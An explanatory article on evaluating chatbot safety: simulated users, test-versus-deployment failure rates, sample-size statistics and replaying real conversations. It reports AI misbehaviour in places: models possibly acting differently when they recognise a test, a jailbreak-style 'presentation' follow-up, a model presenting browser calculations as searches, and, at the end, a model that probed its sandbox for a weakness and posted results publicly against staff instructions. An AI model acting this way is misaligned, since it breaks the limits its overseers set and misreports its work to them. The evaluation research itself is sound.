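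A simulator can pass a check of whether each conversation seems real and still represent the wrong mix of people. Suppose 10% of real users insult the chatbot and no simulated user does. Each simulated conversation could still pass, because most real users are civil, but the test would not measure how the chatbot handles insults.

*The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in standard questionnaires as psychiatric patients and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total scores. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a depression questionnaire, real people with fairly high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. The simulated patients tended to report nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas a real patient may sleep badly but have no trouble concentrating.

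Pretending alone does not explain this. On a trauma questionnaire, students told to fake an injury answered "not at all" about as often as injured students with the same scores, and more often than every model did. In interviews, giving the simulator a real patient's symptoms to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variety, more than larger models or different prompts did.

Instructions can also fail to produce the variety a tester intended. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) varied both how suicidal its simulated users were and how openly they said so. Clinicians found that the users usually showed the intended level of risk, but their openness matched the instructions exactly in only a minority of conversations. Most mismatches were off by one category. A chatbot's failure rate with "secretive" users may therefore partly reflect conversations with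 users who were quite open.

Realism ratings also depend on who gives them. Four clinicians compared two candidate simulators for Mock and colleagues, and rated the one they chose "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. No teenagers checked its messages, although they know better than clinicians how teenagers write to chatbots. Judge models are a poor replacement for human raters, since *PSI-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which judge models and experts ranked simulators in opposite ways. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their characters as approximations that they have not calibrated to real patients.

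### Simulators trained on real messages

Training chat models to be helpful and polite prepares them poorly to play an impatient customer. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead trained a small model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of real conversations. Assistants performed worse when UserLM-8b played the user than when ordinary chat models did. The paper attributes this difference to UserLM-8b's more realistic conversations.

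Liu and colleagues found UserLM-8b closer to real users on most of their measures. For feedback to the chatbot, 6.7% of UserLM-8b's simulated distribution would have to change to match the real one, compared with between 25% and 45% for the simulators that relied on instructions. UserLM-8b did worse at deciding when to end a conversation, which is a weakness in a test where length affects the failure rate. The comparison also favours UserLM-8b because its training data and some of the test conversations came from WildChat. The same overlap affects its result of 0.411 for writing in Mehri and colleagues' study, the best result there.

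Better evidence comes from people who had no part in the training data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained one assistant with a simulator that had learned from real messages and another with a chat model playing the user. In a study with real users, the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 57.3% of comparisons with the other. That training seems to have taught it something useful about people.

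These simulators are less suited to following a detailed script. On τ-bench, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the general-purpose models, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Agents failed more often with it than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its trouble following instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. A safety tester who needs a character with a particular illness and history may have to use a general-purpose model and accept that it is too polite.

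Combining simulators is another option. Mehri and colleagues chose at random between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for each coding conversation, and the divergence from real users fell slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226. Combining similar simulators did not help.

### When a model can tell that the user is simulated

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with a real person. If it becomes more careful, the test will understate its failure rate. It might also become less careful, for example because it treats the conversation as fiction in which nobody can get hurt.

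Simulated users behave differently enough from real people that a simple classifier can usually tell them apart. Mehri and colleagues trained one on users' behaviour, and it was right between 91% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator. The classifier had thousands of labelled examples and was given descriptions of whole conversations, so a chatbot in the middle of a conversation would probably do worse, though it could learn to use the same differences.

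Test results can differ from results in real use for reasons other than the model recognizing the test. For example, OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.3 Instant reported slightly worse self-harm results in tests but not with users online. If the new model had been hiding failures in tests, it should have done better there than in real use. A more likely explanation is that the simulated users were unrepresentative of real ones, though the card does not confirm this.

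A tester can check more directly whether the model recognizes a test by running the same scenarios with messages that people have rewritten in their own words, and by removing obvious signs of a test, such as repeated names or an unnaturally complete opening message. If the failure rate changes, the original style was affecting the result, though not necessarily because the model recognized the test. Where the model's written reasoning is available, the tester should also report how often it mentions a test and compare failure rates with and without such mentions. That comparison can't prove that recognition changed the model's behavior, because the most artificial scenarios may also be the most dangerous ones, and a model may recognize a test without writing it down.

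### What a tester should report

Anyone who publishes a failure rate from simulated users should report enough to show how far it depends on the simulator:

- The results with at least three simulators from different developers, separately as well as averaged. Mehri and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to behave alike, so three versions of GPT would be a weak check.
- A comparison with people on a smaller set of the same scenarios, including easy and hard ones. The report should describe who these people were, and say whether the ranking of the models stayed the same.
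- The length and style of real and simulated conversations: number of turns, words per message, how often users push back, and how much they reveal at the start. If the lengths differ, the tester should compare failure rates at the same turn.
- The full instructions and stopping rule, with results for a few reasonable variations. One version should let the user accept a refusal and another should make them persist. If the instructions tell the simulator to seek failures, the tester should also run a version without that line.
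- How often the simulator broke its instructions. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users contradict their facts, give away answers, drop their character or stop at the wrong time, and reports this separately from the chatbot's score.

When the results look sensible, it is easy to skip checking whether the simulated user followed its instructions. *ARGUS* (2026) examined conversations in which the agent reached the right result even though the simulated user had taken a shortcut or broken its instructions. For one simulator, the rate of these false positives was as high as 64.7%. Similarly, a model could pass a safety test because the simulated user leaves out the suicidal thoughts it was supposed to mention.

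The human sample can be fairly small if failures are common. With 100 human conversations, 1,000 simulated ones and a failure rate of about 20%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their failure rates is roughly 8 points. That is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one between people and the most favourable simulator on τ-bench. The same sample would be almost useless for a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 human conversations would contain it. For rare failures, the tester can still compare how people and simulators behave, and look for the failures in audits of real conversations.

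Running tests with even a small sample of vulnerable people may be unethical. Testers can instead base the simulated users' profiles on real patients' symptoms, as *The Average Patient* recommends, and ask people who have recovered from the illness to check the simulated messages. This would make the simulated users more credible, but it would not validate the failure rate measured with them.

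## From a test result to a failure rate in real use

OpenAI has published two failure rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one on difficult test prompts and one in real ChatGPT conversations. The test prompts are real messages that had caused earlier failures. The second rate comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled about 700,000 conversations from March 2026 and had a judge model grade the last reply in each.

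| Type of failure | Difficult test prompts | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Test rate ÷ real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

Most of the test rates are far too high to describe ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that its benchmarks do not represent average traffic. No single correction would convert them all to real-use rates. Dividing by 330 gives the right rate for harassment but one about five times too low for sexual content. For help with non-violent crime, the model produced no failures in the test but did produce some in real use.

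Changes in a test score can also mislead. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate for hateful content fell from 11.7% to 5.7% on the test prompts but rose from 11.4 to 39.0 per 100,000 replies in real use. The users may have changed as well as the model, since Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during one model's release than between successive models.

Conversation tests also use difficult cases, and their results depend on the conversation length and the users that the tester chose. Most leave out the finished product's filters, memory and standing instructions. These differences can raise or lower the measured failure rate, so we can't assume that a test overstates the danger.

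The production figures cover only users of the Thinking models who let OpenAI use their data, and they exclude Temporary Chats, Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. People with something to hide may prefer Temporary Chat, so the rate across all users could be higher. The judge's mistakes also matter more when failures are this rare. If the judge wrongly flagged 4 in every 100,000 safe replies, those errors alone would produce the self-harm figure.

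### Weighting each type of conversation by its share

A tester who knows what real traffic looks like can combine results from several tests. If w is the share of conversations that belong to a type and f is the failure rate for that type, the deployment rate is

w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + ... + wk × fk,

where the k types cover all conversations and the shares add up to 100%. The numbers in this example are invented:

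| Length | Share of conversations | Conversation failure rate | Contribution to overall rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 70% | 1% | 0.70 points | 22% |
| 5 turns | 25% | 5% | 1.25 points | 39% |
| 30 turns | 5% | 25% | 1.25 points | 39% |
| All | 100% | | 3.2% | 100% |

A single-turn test of this product would give a failure rate of 1%, and a test of 30-turn conversations would give 25%. The rate in deployment is 3.2%, and the longest 5% of conversations account for 39% of the failures.

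The model in this example doesn't get worse as a conversation continues. A constant 1% chance of failure on each turn would produce failure rates of 1%, 4.9% and 26%, almost the same as those in the table. The long conversations account for so many failures because they contain 43% of all the turns. If another 5% of conversations had 30 turns instead of one, the deployment failure rate would rise to 4.4% with no change to the model.

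The conversation types should separate not only lengths but also topics, hostile and ordinary users, and versions of the product with different safeguards. Serious failures also need a separate rate, because they may barely change the overall one. If one conversation in 1,000 is hostile and a quarter of those fail, they add only 0.025 percentage points to the overall rate, but they may include the most dangerous replies.

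Leaving out a type of conversation amounts to assuming that it never fails. If nobody has tested a type that makes up 2% of traffic, the overall rate could be up to two percentage points too low. Common types need careful testing as well. With 1,000 test conversations of each length in the example, the 95% margin of error on the 3.2% estimate is about 0.6 percentage points, and more than half of the variance comes from the one-turn conversations.

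### How long real conversations are

Public data on conversation length are patchy. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives average lengths for two collections, ShareChat and WildChat. ShareChat contains conversations that users made public. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

| Collection and product | Mean turns | Median turns |
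|---|---|---|
| ShareChat, Gemini | 11.2 | 3 |
| ShareChat, ChatGPT | 7.5 | 3 |
| ShareChat, Grok | 6.2 | 3 |
| ShareChat, Perplexity | 1.6 | 1 |
| WildChat, ChatGPT | 3.3 | 2 |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of conversations are very long. The mean is more useful for estimating failures because, when the hazard per turn is small and constant, the conversation failure rate is roughly the hazard multiplied by the mean length. At these mean lengths, the same hazard would cause about seven times as many failed conversations on Gemini as on Perplexity.

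Neither collection is a random sample of a chatbot's traffic, and people may be more likely to share long or unusual conversations. Studies also disagree about how long WildChat conversations are. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that over 60% of them have two "turns", but it appears to count each message separately. If so, most WildChat conversations have a single turn by the usual count, and the median is one rather than the two shown in the table. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that about 67% of their WildChat sample had two user messages or fewer.

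*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) has better data for one customer-service product. Of 4,000 real conversations, 24.3% had a single user message. The median was three user messages and the 95th percentile was ten. Simulated conversations for the same product had a median of six, and none went past eight. To estimate a failure rate for real use, a tester would have to reweight the simulated results to match the real mix of lengths up to eight messages, and run new tests for longer conversations.

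A count of turns also leaves out what a product has stored from earlier chats. With memory switched on, a one-message conversation may still draw on weeks of history.

### Failures that depend on earlier turns

Reweighting the results of a single-turn test cannot reveal failures that depend on something the user said earlier. *Hy-MultiTurn* gives a rough idea of how common such failures are. A language model labelled the most serious problem in each of 1,875 real conversations with a Chinese chatbot and found a substantial one in 1,354 of them. In 643 of those, or 47.5%, the problem matched one of six ways of mishandling a conversation, such as forgetting a requirement or using a figure that the user had since changed. The other problems were mostly invented facts, technical faults, gaps in knowledge and problems with safety or refusals.

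The 47.5% is best read as evidence that failures that depend on earlier turns are common in longer conversations that go wrong. It doesn't apply to all chatbot failures, because the sample left out short chats and any conversation that a first filter had not flagged. The audit is also mainly about ability and puts safety problems outside its six categories, although some of those may have depended on earlier turns too.

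### Developer access and the finished product

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through developer access and on the ChatGPT website. A language model played users with delusions, conspiracy theories or grand scientific ideas. For the website, research assistants copied each message across by hand. The study ran 14 scenarios with each model on each route, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns. Two research assistants scored every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

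GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through developer access as it did on the website. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website than through developer access. Testing only through developer access would therefore have made the website version of GPT-4o look worse than it was and exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

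Test length also affected the comparison. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most often around turn 4 and GPT-5 near the end, so a five-turn test would have favoured GPT-4o.

The size of these differences is uncertain because the tests used only 14 conversations per model and route, each run once. The two assistants' scores for individual behaviours also correlated at only 0.41. But OpenAI describes the developer versions as matching the models on its website, so even a rough test should have produced closer results for GPT-4o. The website tests used temporary chats, so they do not show the effect of memory.

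A result can also go out of date quickly. A test of GPT-5 through developer access in August 2025 found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same 14 opening prompts and found roughly the reverse. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests, so the difference is more likely to come from a change in GPT-5 than from a change in the testing. A published failure rate therefore needs a test date and a route of access as well as a model name.

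### Ash in tests and in real use

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares published safety tests with 20,000 real conversations on Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. It reports that failure rates for suicide and self-injury were far higher in the tests than in real use. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

They ran each test prompt or script 100 times on Ash and on several OpenAI models, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are some of the results on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders:

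| Test | What the table counts | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions about suicide | Direct answers | 11.27% | 54.40% | 60.17% |
| 10 prompts on suicide and self-harm | Harmful replies | 0.4% | 12.0% | 29.0% |
| Second turn of the same test: "This is for a presentation" | Harmful replies | 10.0% | 13.0% | 23.0% |
| Plainly unsafe requests | Unsafe replies | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
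| Scripted jailbreaks of 9 and 11 turns | Replies with usable information on methods | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.75% |

Ash's highest figure, 11.27%, is weak evidence of danger. The 30 questions include how many people in the United States die by suicide each year, which is harmless to answer directly. Almost all of Ash's direct answers were to questions clinicians had rated medium risk or lower. On the six riskiest questions, Ash and GPT-5.2 each answered directly 0.17% of the time.

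The follow-up about a presentation had a clearer effect. It raised Ash's rate of harmful replies from 0.4% to 10.0%, though GPT-5.2's rate fell. These figures come from only ten prompts, so other prompts could give quite different results.

For the real conversations, Stamatis and colleagues ran a judge model four times on each transcript to look for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash has a separate classifier that checks for such risk and can display crisis resources. Clinical psychologists reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier did not.

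| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations with a flag | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for psychologists to review | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed risk, but no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The psychologists found that Ash failed to give crisis resources in three cases of self-injury and in no cases of suicide risk. In one of the three, the user's last message contained the letters "SH", which probably meant self-harm. In another, Ash got the user to agree to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning a hotline, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. Stamatis and colleagues regard all three as borderline.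 The three cases are 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged.

The 0.015% figure is low partly because most people who talked to Ash did not mention suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, whereas every prompt in the tests above concerned one of them. It is fairer to divide by the number of conversations with a real risk. The psychologists confirmed 80 of these, and the classifier had caught as many as 456 more that they did not review. Ash therefore missed between 0.6% and 3.8% of the known cases. Three of its test results in the first table are below that range and two are above it.

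Even that comparison is loose, because the tests mostly checked for harmful or direct answers, while the audit checked for missing crisis resources. A reply that described a method of self-harm and then gave a hotline number would fail most of the tests and pass the audit. The tests also ran Ash's conversational model without the classifier, which caught more than half of the flagged conversations in real use. Some of the difference between the tests and real use may therefore be a real benefit of the classifier.

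The audit could also have missed failures, because nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. The judge may miss the same indirect language that Ash misses. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figure a lower bound. The fall from three misses to none is not evidence of improvement, because the rule for flags was stricter in December.

The study is still useful evidence that Ash usually gives crisis resources when someone plainly needs them. The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. But the study doesn't establish that published tests overstate risk, even for Ash.

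### What zero failures can rule out

When a test of n independent conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Conversations with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
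|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

If the sample contains one failure, the limit is about 4.7/n, and with three it is about 7.8/n.

The rule assumes that the sample represents real use and that the reviewers would notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles. For Ash, zero missed suicide cases in 20,000 conversations would mean a rate below 0.015% only if the judge and the psychologists could not have overlooked one. If a check of 300 random conversations from the 19,200 unflagged ones found no missed cases, the upper limit would still be 1%, or 192 missed cases. The limit for people at risk is much higher than 0.015%, because at most 536 of the known conversations involved suicide or self-injury, and even if all 536 had involved suicide, the limit would be about 0.6%.

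Measuring rare failures therefore requires very large samples. GPT-5.4's self-harm rate in real use was 3.7 per 100,000 replies. To show with 95% confidence that a new model does better, a tester would need about 81,000 representative replies with no failures. A typical safety benchmark has far fewer prompts, and they aren't representative of real use.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

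A developer with access to real conversations can estimate before release how often a new model will fail in real use. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model graded the replies. After release, the researchers measured how often the same failures occurred in real use and compared that rate with their estimate.

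When a rate for disallowed content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult test prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

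Some forecasts were much worse. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The real rate was 35.2. For replies that encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, the prediction was 10.6 and the real rate was 32.1. Across all 20 kinds of failure, the replays were no better on average than assuming GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The researchers also revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before they saw the real results.

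Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations begun by GPT-5.2 with its replies in conversations it had begun itself. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The source of the earlier conversation therefore affected failure rates, but for most failures the effect wasn't very large. Users may also have asked different things in the two sets of conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the model's own earlier replies.

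A replay produces only one new reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded or whether the new model would have gone wrong later. Preliminary attempts to simulate several turns did not improve the forecasts much. Replays also give a failure rate per reply, not per conversation.

Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. When asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It gave that label to nearly all examples from conventional tests, which were mostly coding problems, exam questions or scenarios designed to get a model to misbehave.

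Outside researchers can do something similar with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models, and their estimated failure rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but not to rank two similar models. The estimates were much worse for failures involving tools or long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

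Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misbehaviour. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses simulated conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97, although the WildChat conversations were mostly short and ordinary, while Petri applied deliberate pressure over several turns. Sheahan and Carroll cautiously suggest that everyday mistakes largely determine Petri's overall scores too, though it is also possible that ordinary failures predict serious ones. GPT-5.4 may have favoured other OpenAI models when it judged the WildChat replies.

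Replaying old conversations is unlikely to reveal failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and still uses adversarial tests for rarer dangers. Old conversations also lack situations that arise only in a new kind of product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running internal model that staff had told to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its restricted environment, found one, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, so their records would not have shown what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI paused staff access to the model, added safeguards, and later replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of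 the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.
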